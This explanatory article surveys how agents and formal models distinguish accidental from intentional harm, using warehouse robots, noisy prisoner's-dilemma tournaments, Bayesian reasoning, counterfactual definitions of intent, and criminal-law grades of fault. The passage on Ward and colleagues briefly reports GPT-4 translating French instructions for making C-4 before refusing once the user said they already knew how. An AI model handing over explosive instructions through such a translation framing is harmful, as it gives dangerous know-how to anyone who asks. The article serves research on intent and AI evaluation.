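# Telling accidental from intentional actions in learned models of other agents

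## What makes a harmful act an accident

When one agent harms another, the harmed agent can usually see what happened, but it must infer what the other was trying to do, and its best reply depends on that intention. Courts face this problem when they try a defendant, people face it when a colleague fails to answer a message, and programs and robots face it when they deal with one another repeatedly. Some programs and robots use an opponent model, which is one agent's model of how another agent behaves (the other need not be hostile). In such a model, the other agent's intention is a latent variable, a quantity that is assumed to exist but cannot be observed.

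Suppose two robots, A and B, work in the same warehouse for rival contractors, and each contractor earns a fee for every crate its robot ships. A knocks over a stack of crates that B has built. B loses an hour's work, and A's contractor gains from the delay. B's software must then determine how to treat A. It can infer that A intended the harm, or it can adopt an accident hypothesis, which attributes the harm to a failure or to chance.

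### Four kinds of accident

Suppose A's controller chose to stop half a metre short of the stack, but a worn brake let the robot roll on. The intended action, which A chose, was to stop. The executed action, which took place and which B could observe, was to drive into the crates. A difference between the two is an execution error, or slip. The cause can lie inside the agent or outside it. *Efficient human-machine control with asymmetric marginal reliability input devices*, a paper on people steering machines through unreliable controls, lists forgotten or misordered steps, muscle tremor, and disturbances such as vibration inside a vehicle.

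In another version of the case, the brake works, and A drives into the stack on purpose because its inventory wrongly lists the crates as its own empties, due for flattening. A moves exactly as it chose to. The harm comes from a mistaken belief, which is a false belief on which an agent acts, so that a correctly executed plan does unexpected harm. This version is hard for B to classify because A did intend to knock over that stack, and only the false inventory entry distinguishes the act from sabotage.

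A may also hold true beliefs, choose sensibly, move exactly as chosen and still do the damage through bad luck. Suppose it places a crate that weighs far less than the shelf's rated load on the shelf above B's stack, and a bracket of a kind that almost never fails gives way. A's belief about the bracket was not mistaken if A gave failure a tiny probability and that probability was correct. The psychologist James Reason leaves chance out of his definition of error for this reason. He treats good luck the same way. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes his remark that a sliced golf ball which bounces off a tree and onto the green is hardly correct performance.

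A harmful act can also come from poor planning, even when the agent's knowledge and execution are both fine. Suppose A knows where the stack stands and how wide its own load is, but picks a route at full speed with two centimetres to spare. The load sways, as is normal, and hits the crates. *A Plea for Excuses* (Austin, 1957) describes the same failure in someone who can solve quadratic equations and has all the facts about the pipes, cisterns and plumbers, but concludes that the job needs a fractional number of men. A's planning was reckless if it saw the risk and went ahead without good reason, and negligent if it missed a risk that a reasonable agent would have noticed.

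Reason makes fewer distinctions than this. In his chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, he asks whether the actions went as planned (if not, the failure is a slip or a lapse) and then whether they achieved the desired outcome (if not, it is probably a "mistake"). His category of mistakes includes both the false inventory and the bad route, and *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* still groups misconceptions with badly applied plans. An observer who expects to meet the same agent again benefits from distinguishing the two, because correcting the inventory entry removes the danger to B's crates, whereas a robot that plans routes badly will hit other things later.

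Everyday English does not reliably distinguish these cases either. In Austin's best-known illustration, a man decides to shoot his own donkey. In one version, he shoots his neighbour's donkey because he mistakes it for his own. In the other, he aims at the right donkey, but the animals move as he fires and he hits his neighbour's. Austin expected every reader to call the first a mistake and the second an accident. Hansen and Chemla (2015), in *Linguistic experiments and ordinary language philosophy*, gave each participant one of the stories and asked which phrase fitted best. For the wrong donkey, 96 of 118 people chose "by mistake". For the moving animals, 58 chose "by accident" and 65 "by mistake", so neither phrase was clearly preferred. Responses to the two stories did differ reliably, so people hear some difference between the phrases, but an agent's report of "an accident" does not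 establish which of the four things happened.

Real cases can also combine a mistaken belief with a slip. Austin reprints the 1874 Shrewsbury trial of Finney, an asylum attendant who scalded a patient to death in a bath. Finney had asked the patient to get out. A new attendant then distracted Finney with a question, and he turned on the hot tap. By his own account, he thought the patient had left the bath, a mistaken belief, and he had not meant to turn on the hot tap, a slip. Neither error alone would have killed the patient.

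### When the fault lies with the observer

In all of those versions, A brought the stack down. Suppose instead that A passed it cleanly and a forklift bumped it a moment later, but B's camera dropped frames and B logged a collision with A. This is a perception error, in which an observer misreports an action that was executed as intended. A has nothing to repair and probably doesn't know that anything went wrong, so it cannot explain itself.

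Engineers meet both problems in radio networks, where each node depends on others to pass its data along. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015) distinguishes between a node misreading its neighbours' actions and interference altering the node's own action. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), a mathematical study of cooperation through reputation, also models the two separately. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, deliberately merge them. They define noise as a gap between intended and actual outcomes that the actor knows about and the partner does not. In one of their examples, an e-mail goes unanswered because a local network broke down, and the person waiting for the reply may well decide to make the other wait next time. Merging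 the two problems does little harm when predicting that reaction, since the partner sees the same thing either way. But an observer that wants to fix the problem needs the distinction, because otherwise B could avoid A for weeks when the actual fault is a camera that needs replacing.

### One flipped move

Game theorists study the same question with almost everything else removed. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs that Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, report for a 2005 tournament of computer programs, a single round pays as follows (player 1's points come first):

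| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two rounds of mutual cooperation also earn each player more (6 points) than taking turns exploiting each other (5 points). The players play many rounds without knowing how many, and each learns the other's move after every round.

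The noisy version adds one rule: with probability ε, the noise level, the game replaces a player's intended move with the opposite one. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) describes this as a mistake that happens after the player has decided what to play. In the 2005 tournament, ε was 10%. The flipped move counted as the player's actual move and determined the points, and neither player could tell whether the other's move was the intended one.

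Suppose both players mean to cooperate, but noise flips player 2's move to defection. Player 1 gets 0 instead of the expected 3, and player 2 gets 5. A deliberate defection would have produced the same moves and payoffs. At a noise level of 10%, about 19% of rounds contain at least one flipped move, so player 1 will often have to judge whether a defection was deliberate. If both play Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, a single flip can start a long run of retaliation.

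The game contains only execution errors. The players have no inventory to misread and no shelf to overload. The tournament also had no perception errors, which Au and Nau distinguish from execution errors because misreading a move doesn't change the score. A player that cooperated and could see its own 3 points would know that a reported defection was false. So when a player sees a defection in this game, the only thing left to work out is whether the other player intended it.

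### What a single harmful act is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the answer as a probability. The observer starts with a prior, the probability it gave to hostility before the act. It multiplies the prior by the chance that a hostile agent would have acted in this way, and divides by the overall chance of seeing such an act from anyone. The result is the posterior, the probability of hostility once the act has been taken into account. With H for hostile, F for friendly and E for the harmful act:

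$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid F)\,P(F)}$$

Let 10% of agents be hostile. Hostile agents always intend the harm, friendly agents never do, and noise flips 5% of moves, so a hostile agent does the harm 95% of the time and a friendly one 5% of the time. Then

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.095}{0.140} \approx 0.68$$

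In a group of 1,000 agents, 100 are hostile and 900 are friendly. Of the hostile agents, 95 do the harm, and 45 of the friendly ones do it by accident. Nearly a third of the 140 harmful acts therefore come from friendly agents.

This figure depends heavily on the prior. If 1% of agents are hostile, an agent that performs the same act has a 16% probability of being hostile. That probability rises to 50% if 5% of agents are hostile, and to 95% if half are. An observer that reasons "hostile agents do this 95% of the time, so this agent is 95% likely to be hostile" has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that half of all agents are hostile.

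The noise level also matters. Raising it from 5% to the tournament's 10%, with 10% of agents still hostile, lowers the posterior from 68% to 50%, mostly because friendly agents do harm more often. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* assumes that agents who intend to cooperate sometimes defect, for example because they lack the resources, but that intended defections always succeed. Under that assumption, 5% errors give a posterior of 69%, close to the earlier 68%.

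An observer at 68% can err by retaliating against an accident or by excusing an attack. In the game, if retaliation ends a cooperative relationship, each side loses 2 points a round, the difference between 3 and 1. A victim who excuses a real defector loses 1 point a round, the difference between 1 and 0, until they stop tolerating the defections. Au and Nau found cooperation hard to restore once both sides were defecting, and they judged some temporary tolerance worthwhile. Outside the game, the stakes can be far less even. Van Lange and colleagues cite the South Korean airliner that strayed over the Soviet Union by mistake. Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard, and Cold War tension rose sharply for a short time. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a literature review, notes the opposite error, in which people sometimes take a robot's intentional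 but unexpected behaviour for a malfunction.

### What else an observer can use

More evidence, some of it perhaps from the act itself, can move the probability far from 68%. A move in the game is only "cooperate" or "defect", but a robot leaves tracks, and skid marks in front of the stack would be evidence for the worn brake over sabotage. The amount of damage is a poorer guide. Reason points out that the same sort of absent-minded slip can lead someone to switch on a kettle instead of a toaster or contribute to the Chernobyl disaster, and that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to presume a monumental blunder behind a fatal result.

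The past record often counts for more. Under the assumptions of the worked case, a friendly agent is 19 times as likely as a hostile one to cooperate in any given round. One cooperative move before the incident therefore lowers the probability of hostility from 68% to 10%, and two lower it to below 1%. Likewise, if A cooperates in the round after the incident, the probability falls to 10%, and if it does harm again, the probability rises to about 98%. Au and Nau therefore advise an observer to base its judgment on evidence from both before and after the incident.

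Those figures assume that noise affects each round independently and that an agent's intentions stay fixed, but either assumption can be false. A worn brake will fail again, so a second collision by the same robot is weaker evidence of malice than the figures imply. A hostile agent can also behave well for a while to earn the benefit of the doubt.

What the agent says can also help show whether the harm was an accident. Au and Nau retell a British officer's story from the trenches of the First World War, in which men from both sides were standing in the open when a salvo came over, hurting nobody. As the British swore at them, a German climbed onto his parapet, shouted an apology and blamed the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau think the apology convinced the British because it fit how the German infantry had behaved until then. The same apology from a unit that had been sniping all week would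 have done little to convince them.

Statements can also conflict. The Institute of Medicine describes a heart operation in which an infusion pump let a drug flow freely into a patient, who recovered from the overdose. The anaesthetist was convinced someone had inserted the tubing wrongly, while the nurse who had set up the pumps felt he had failed to check them. By the time the hospital reviewed the case, somebody had thrown the tubing away. Although nobody there suspected malice, the reviewers could not establish whether the cause was the tubing, the flow setting or the device. Establishing the cause is harder still when agents have reason to lie. In *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments* (2006), Au and Nau suggest that agents able to communicate could agree on a protocol for reporting noise. But Au and Nau believe no protocol can guarantee the truth about which action went wrong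 when the agents do not fully trust each other.

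## Formal tests of whether an outcome was intended

The calculations with Bayes' rule assumed that hostile agents intend harm and friendly agents do not, without defining "intend". Duff, a philosopher of law, offered a test that *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses in connection with learning programs. An agent intends those effects without which it would consider its action a failure. When robot A drives into B's stack and the crates stay upright, A has failed if it was trying to delay B, but not if it was only trying to reach the loading bay.

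Researchers still disagree about how to turn this idea into a computation. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls a formal definition an open problem and notes that a well-known textbook on multiagent systems described the attempt as "the road to hell". The four definitions below all compare what an agent did with what it would or could have done under other conditions.

### Removing outcomes from an influence diagram

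*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) represents a decision as an influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Rectangles stand for the agent's choices, circles for states of the world, and diamonds for utilities, which measure how much the agent values each result. The model assumes that the agent follows the best policy, the set of choices with the highest expected utility, which can be computed from the diagram.

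The first example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can throw a switch that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. In the model, the agent gets 5 points for the five survivors and loses 1 for the man's death, so it throws the switch.

To find out what the agent intended, the test removes outcomes from the diagram and computes the best policy again. Without the man on the side track, the agent would still throw the switch (for 5 points instead of 4), so his death is a side effect, neither the agent's goal nor a means to it. Without the five people, throwing the switch would only kill the man, so the agent would not throw it. Saving the five is therefore intended. In general, an intention is the smallest set of foreseen outcomes whose removal would change the best policy.

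In a variant, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley will still kill the five unless it hits the man and stops. Hitting him is now a means of saving the five, and removing the hit would change the agent's policy, so the hit is intended. His death is still a side effect, because the agent would throw the switch even if he survived the collision. People find throwing the switch less permissible in this variant, although the same number of people die, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that the intended hit could explain the difference.

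An observer rarely knows an agent's utilities, so the model gives the observer a prior over them, in which few agents want anyone to die. The model samples utilities from that prior and keeps the samples under which the agent would have acted as it did. The estimated probability that the agent meant to kill is the share of kept samples that include an intention to kill.

To test this, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had 100 people read stories in which a man named Hank throws the switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother, and the stories covered 11 combinations. Participants said whether Hank's act was permissible and whether he acted in order to kill the people on the side track or in order to save those on the main track, answering each question separately. In every combination, they were more willing to say that he intended to save people than that he intended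 to kill. They were most willing to say he intended to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother.

The model's output correlated with the answers at 0.97. It had five free parameters, but a version with three still reached 0.95. But all 11 combinations used the plain side track, so the experiment mainly tested how people infer what Hank wanted. The evidence on the difference between a means and a side effect is the earlier finding about the loop.

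### Intention and blame in a causal model

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention using a causal model (a set of variables linked by equations), the agent's utilities, and the probabilities the agent gives to different ways the world might work. Under this definition, an action was intended if the agent performed it, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to turn out better.

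An intended outcome has to meet three conditions. The agent must have acted to affect the outcome variable, which means that some other action would be at least as good if the variable already had the value the chosen action gives it. The agent must also think the outcome is possible, and no other value it thinks possible can be better for it. Suppose a doctor removes part of a cancerous lung, knowing that the operation may kill the patient, and the patient dies. The doctor intended the patient to survive, because the doctor acted to affect whether the patient lived and survival was the better value.

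The first condition needs care when an agent has several reasons to act. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. He wants both dead and would plant it for either death alone. If either victim were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so a test that treats one death at a time as certain would find that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were all going to happen anyway. Here that set contains both deaths. If Louis wanted only Rufus dead, it would contain only Rufus's death, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

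They measure blame separately. Suppose A takes a corner at full speed with a 40% chance of hitting B's crates, when slowing down would have cut the chance to 5%. The difference, δ, is 0.35. The degree of blameworthiness reduces this figure if the safer action would have cost the agent more:

$$\text{blameworthiness} = \delta \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\ 0)}{N}$$

Here c(a) is the cost of what the agent did, c(a′) is the cost of the alternative, and N is a number greater than the cost of any action. The larger N is, the less cost excuses the agent. If slowing down costs A 2 units more and N is 10, A's blameworthiness falls to 0.28. If there are several alternatives, the agent's blameworthiness is the highest figure that any of them gives. An agent can be blameworthy for harm it did not intend. For example, the person who throws the trolley switch did not intend the one death but is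 fully blameworthy for it on this measure.

The results depend on how the modeller describes the case. If one variable represents both the trolley hitting the man on the loop and his death, his death counts as intended, because it is then what stops the trolley. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this description suits an agent who cannot imagine the man surviving the hit.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intended actions also has trouble with slips. A's contractor gains when B is delayed. If A's brake fails and A rolls into the stack, the collision may have been the best available action by A's own utilities, and the test would then class it as intended. An example from the philosopher Donald Davidson raises the same problem. A climber could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner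 reply that the climber had no alternative at that moment, so the action was not intended. The same reply works for A's collision, but only if the observer already knows that the brake failed.

### Guaranteeing the outcome under another action

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on the causal-model definition. In their version, an agent that chose action a intended an outcome o if guaranteeing o under some other action a′ would have made a′ just as good for the agent:

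$$EU(a) \le EU(a' \text{ with } o \text{ guaranteed})$$

In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout adds 100 to his utility, the fire itself subtracts 10, and the loss of the car subtracts 5. Burning the garage then has an expected utility of 85, and doing nothing has an expected utility of 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and Bob would not start the fire, so he intended the payout. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would be worth −5 and Bob would still start the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

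In another example, a robotic surgeon operates on a patient with a brain tumour who will probably die in surgery but will certainly die without it. Suppose survival is worth 100 and has a 10% chance with surgery, and operating subtracts 1, so the expected value of operating is 9. The patient dies. If death were guaranteed without surgery, not operating would still be worth 0, which is less than 9, so the robot did not intend the death. If survival were guaranteed without surgery, not operating would be worth 100, which is more than 9, so the robot would have intended the patient's survival had the patient lived.

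Outcomes that an agent brings about as means to a goal pass this test. A robot sent to make coffee has to get the beans and run the machine, and it would skip either step if somebody guaranteed the result. The law also treats a means as intended. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, even though his aim was to expose corruption.

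Under these tests, a side effect is not intended, even if the agent was certain it would happen. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applied the 2015 and 2018 definitions to a man who bombs his own plane for the insurance. Under both, he did not intend the passengers' deaths, although an English court can still convict him of murder. Logicians' systems tend to have the opposite problem of counting too many consequences as intended. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that even a recent theory designed to avoid this problem still has it.

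Ward and colleagues also give a version that needs no utilities. An experimenter fixes an outcome in the environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game where the player collects a coin, normally at the far right of the level. One trained program kept running to the end of the level even when experimenters put the coin in front of it, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, which is evidence that it had intended to get the coin.

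This version matches the original only if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. The test can also mislead when the change gives the agent new information. In one trial, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. By this test, GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have revealed to GPT-4 what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

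*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts this definition so that misleading someone by accident does not count as deception.

### Comparing a policy with the best and worst possible

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, describe the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Their method also requires the agent's full policy, here a rule that gives its action in every state, but it uses neither utilities nor beliefs.

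For any state before the harm, they compute three probabilities of reaching it: under the agent's own policy (P), under the policy most likely to cause it (P<sub>max</sub>), and under the policy least likely to cause it (P<sub>min</sub>). These give the intention-quotient:

$$\rho = \frac{P - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

A quotient of 1 means that no available policy made the harm more likely, and 0 means that none made it less likely. The denominator, called the scope of agency, measures how much the agent could influence the result. If it is small, the quotient means little. For a sequence of states, the quotient is averaged, with more weight given to states where the agent had more influence.

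In an experiment by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a simulated car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the car's view. The researchers drew conclusions only when the scope of agency was at least 0.5. In those cases, they treated a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, so they could not draw a conclusion from the collision alone.

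They then generated similar collisions, varying how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was present. With 21 sequences, the average quotient was 0.84 and the scope reached 0.50, enough to count as evidence that the car had aimed for the collision. They ran two other driving policies through the same procedure. One scored 0.14, clear evidence against intent, and the other scored 0.53, which was still inconclusive after 100 sequences.

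A high quotient shows that a policy made harm likely, but not why. A car built only to arrive quickly might also score high. If Bob's only options are to burn the garage or leave it alone, the quotient and the scope are both 1 for the payout and for the destruction of Alice's car, so the calculation cannot distinguish his goal from its side effect. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only incomplete evidence of intent, partly because their method does not include the agent's beliefs.

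### Lucky hits, failed attempts and bad options

An assassin fires from so far away that he expects to miss, but he kills his target. Ashton reports the legal view that the assassin intended the death, since otherwise people could attempt long shots without being punished. Suppose the chance of a hit is 2%, and the assassin values the death at 100 and a miss at 0. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition, he intended the death because it was possible and was the best result for him, although they admit that people would often say "hopes" instead of "intends" when the odds are so poor. He also intended it under Ward and colleagues' definition, because he would have had no reason to shoot if the target were going to die anyway.

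The 2015 definition is less stable. It first selects the foreseen outcome with the highest product of utility and probability. The hit scores 2 and the miss 0, so the definition selects the hit. Adding 10 to the utility of every outcome does not change the assassin's preferences, but the hit then scores 2.2 and the miss 9.8, so the definition selects the miss. The intention-quotient fails for another reason. If no available policy offers a better than 2% chance of a hit, the scope of agency is at most 0.02, and the method is inconclusive unless similar scenarios, perhaps with a nearer target, raise that figure.

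Luck can also produce the desired result without the agent's help. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a spy sends a signal to lure submarines into a minefield. The signal is lost, but a submarine wanders in by chance. The spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever he did. The 2018 definition works poorly in some cases of this kind. Ward and colleagues describe a program that recommends videos and gains most when a user falls asleep with the app running, though it cannot influence whether this happens. Because the definition counts only the best possible outcome, it implies that the program intends the user to fall asleep and does not intend the ordinary viewing it actually causes.

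If the assassin misses, the 2015 and 2018 definitions give the same answer as before, because both concern the decision as it stood before the shot. Ward and colleagues' definition covers outcomes that an agent intentionally causes, and the assassin has caused no death. They still hold that intent does not depend on success, because he chose to shoot for the sake of the cases in which the bullet hits. The intention-quotient likewise does not depend on whether the harm happened, although Cano Córdoba and colleagues designed their procedure for use after a harm.

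In a stricter version, the assassin shoots a man without knowing that the man is already dead. A British court can convict him of attempted murder on the facts as he believed them. The first three definitions can give the same result if the model contains his beliefs. In a Markov decision process built from the true facts, no policy can cause the man's death, so the scope of agency is zero and the method gives no evidence of intent.

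The last case is an agent with no good alternative. A father throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the child will die inside. Under the first three definitions, he did not intend the injury, because he would throw the child even if the fall were harmless, and staying inside would still be worse even if it guaranteed the same injury. The intention-quotient wrongly implies that he did intend it. If the harmful state is "injured by the fall", throwing the child makes it certain and staying makes it impossible, so both the quotient and the scope are 1.

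Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended only if the agent had at least two possible actions, so a person with epilepsy does not intend a seizure. Someone who complies with a gun to their head intends to comply if the modeller counts refusing and dying as an option, but not otherwise.

### What an observer would need to know

| Test | Agent's utilities | Agent's beliefs | Agent's policy |
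|---|---|---|---|
| Influence diagram (2015) | Needed, or a prior over them | Needed, as the structure of the diagram | Computed from the utilities |
| Causal model (2018) | Needed, even for impossible situations | Needed, as probabilities | Only the action taken |
| Guaranteed outcome (2024) | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Guaranteed outcome, tested on behaviour (2024) | Not needed | Must match the observer's causal model | Needed, including how it changes when outcomes are fixed |
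| Intention-quotient (2023) | Not needed | Not used | Needed in full |

After one collision, B has none of these, because it has seen only one executed action. Courts are in a similar position. Ashton quotes a trial judge who told an English jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside, and had to rely on what he did, what he said and the circumstances. Investigators may be able to inspect a program, but Ashton notes that some learning programs never explicitly predict the results of their actions, so the program may contain no stated belief about them.

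B could estimate A's utilities and beliefs from its past behaviour, and a long enough record would also reveal much of A's policy. The beliefs matter most in the false inventory case, where A believes B's crates are its own. If B's model includes this false belief, destroying B's crates was not A's reason for acting, and the first three definitions class the loss as unintended. If the model instead assumes that A knew whose crates they were, A appears to have driven straight at B's crates when it could easily have avoided them. The intention-quotient would then be close to 1, and B would mistake A's error for an attack.

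## Foreseen side effects, recklessness and negligence

Under most of the formal tests, Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car when he burned down his garage, just as a driver whose brakes fail without warning does not intend the crash. But Alice has good reason to treat Bob differently from the driver, because Bob knew what would happen to her car and lit the fire anyway. Criminal lawyers handle such cases by grading fault, with several grades between intentional harm and blameless accident.

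### The grades in the Model Penal Code

The *Model Penal Code* is a pattern for American criminal law that the American Law Institute completed in 1962. According to Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *The Language of Mens Rea* (the Latin term means "guilty mind"), 34 states have adopted it or borrowed heavily from it. For a harmful result, it defines four grades:

- A person acts **purposely** if causing the result is their conscious object.
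- A person acts **knowingly** if they are aware that the result is practically certain.
- A person acts **recklessly** if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- A person acts **negligently** if they should have been aware of such a risk, and missing it was a gross departure from reasonable care.

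The Code gives "intentionally" the same meaning as "purposely", so a harm that someone merely foresaw is not intentional. Proof of a higher grade of culpability satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If the definition of an offence doesn't name a grade, the prosecution must show at least recklessness.

To apply the grades to the warehouse, suppose A is carrying a load five centimetres wider than the gap between B's stack and the wall. A drives into the gap and the stack falls. The movement and the damage are the same in every version below.

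If A has measured the gap and drives in because a delay to B will benefit A's contractor, A acts purposely. If A has measured it but drives in only to save two minutes, and its software gives no weight to other contractors' crates, A acts knowingly. A acts recklessly if it has only a blurred camera image, estimates from it a 30% chance of a collision, and goes ahead to save the two minutes. A is negligent if it assumes the gap is as wide as most others without measuring it, when a reasonable robot would have measured. If A did measure, but its recently calibrated sensor gave the wrong width, it acted on a mistaken belief and was not at fault.

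The worn brake is different because the Code requires a voluntary act before any question of grade arises, and reflexes and convulsions don't count as voluntary. A robot that rolls on after choosing to stop is not doing anything comparable to a voluntary act at that moment, though it might have been reckless to set out with a brake it knew was worn. The false inventory is harder. Under the Code, a mistake is a defence if it removes the state of mind that the offence requires. A believed the crates were its own empties, so it did not purposely destroy B's property. But if the offence requires only negligence, and a glance at the label would have shown B's name, the mistake does not excuse A.

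### Why people call a foreseen harm intentional

Most people do not use "intentionally" as the Code does. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about the chairman of a company. In the first, the vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The second version replaces "harm" with "help". In the first group, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the second group said that he had helped it intentionally.

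Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a military story. A lieutenant sends a squad to the top of a hill and cares only about taking the hill. When the order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 70% said he had not done so intentionally. In both experiments, the person in charge foresaw the side effect and was indifferent to it in each version, so foresight and indifference cannot explain the difference in the answers.

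Later experimenters have found the same pattern many times, including in cases where the agent was not certain that harm would follow. Ginther and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Mueller, Solan and Darley in which an employer sends a workman to do an emergency repair and the workman is electrocuted. Participants tended to call the injury intentional even when the employer had only been reckless. When the employer believed there was a 3% chance of injury, 35% of participants said he had acted intentionally.

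Researchers agree less about the cause. Knobe suggested that people apply the concept of intentional action more readily to effects they regard as bad. On a scale from 0 to 6, his participants gave an average of 4.8 for blame in the harmful versions and 1.4 for praise in the helpful ones, and these ratings correlated with the judgments about intention at 0.53. The correlation alone doesn't establish his explanation, because participants might have blamed the chairman more if they had already decided that he acted intentionally.

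Adams and Steadman, two philosophers Knobe answered in a later paper, accepted his results about ordinary language but doubted that they revealed the underlying concept. In conversation, "he didn't do it intentionally" usually works as an excuse, so people who blame the chairman may avoid saying it, whatever they think he intended. Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, proposed a third explanation that doesn't require moral judgment. He suggested that people regard a cost as intentional when someone accepts it to gain something. On his account, people call the environmental harm intentional but not the environmental help because only the harm is a cost of the chairman's profits.

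Feltz's review *The Knobe Effect* divides explanations of the effect into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that do not. The story itself may also cause part of the effect. Knobe summarises it as a case of a man who foresees a side effect and doesn't care about it, but participants read about a man who brushes aside a colleague's warning, and the helpful version contains no such warning.

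Whichever of these explanations is right, human reports of intent are ambiguous for an observer that relies on them. If a warehouse worker reports that A hit the stack "intentionally", the worker may mean that A wanted the crates to fall, that A knew they would fall, or perhaps only that A took a risk. Training B on thousands of such reports would teach it to predict the human label, which covers at least three of the Code's grades. Asking whether A acted *in order to* knock over the stack, using the wording from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' trolley experiment, comes closer to asking about purpose.

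### Whether people can separate knowledge from recklessness

American jurors often have to distinguish the Code's grades. *Sorting Guilty Minds*, a 2011 study that shares several authors with *The Language of Mens Rea*, tested how well people do this. It used 30 short stories about a man named John whose action leads to some result, such as a rock hitting a neighbour's window. Each story had five versions, one for each grade and one in which John was blameless, and only the sentence about his state of mind changed. Each participant read one version of each story.

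With the definitions in front of them, participants chose the right category for 88% of the blameless versions and 78% of the purposeful ones. They did much worse on the three categories in between, scoring 50% for knowledge, 48% for negligence and 40% for recklessness. Random guessing among five categories would give 20%. The stories also stated John's state of mind outright, for instance that he was aware of a substantial risk and chose to ignore it. Jurors usually have to infer this from circumstances, as B does.

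In other versions of the experiment, participants rated how much punishment John deserved. They punished purpose most and negligence least among the four grades, as the Code's drafters would have expected. But they punished knowledge no more than recklessness, and sometimes less.

People might punish reckless and knowing actions alike because they can't see the difference, or because they see it and think it unimportant. Ginther and colleagues tested this with more than 1,600 new participants and clearer wording. For example, they removed "consciously disregards" from the definition of recklessness, because the phrase could suggest that someone who acts knowingly does not disregard a risk. The clearer wording helped people recognise recklessness, although recklessness and knowledge remained by far the hardest grades to identify. Punishment didn't change. In the 2011 data, even participants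 who correctly sorted more than 75% of the stories punished the two grades alike. This favours the explanation that people see the difference but think it unimportant, at least for harmful results.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In 1992, Severance, Goodman and Loftus found that students could reliably distinguish only purpose from negligence, whereas Robinson and Darley found in the 1990s that people assigned more liability to knowing offences than to reckless ones. Ginther, Shen and Bonnie were more optimistic about jurors in a later study, *Decoding Guilty Minds*. With little or no training, their participants could apply the Code's framework largely as its drafters assumed, but they tended to think recklessness deserved punishment where legislatures and courts usually require knowledge.

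If people blame reckless and knowing harm equally, B may not need to distinguish them to decide how angry to be, but it still needs to do so to predict what A will do. A reckless robot may stop when it learns that a collision is certain, whereas a robot that already knew this and drove in anyway has no new reason to stop.

### Three quantities in a model of the agent

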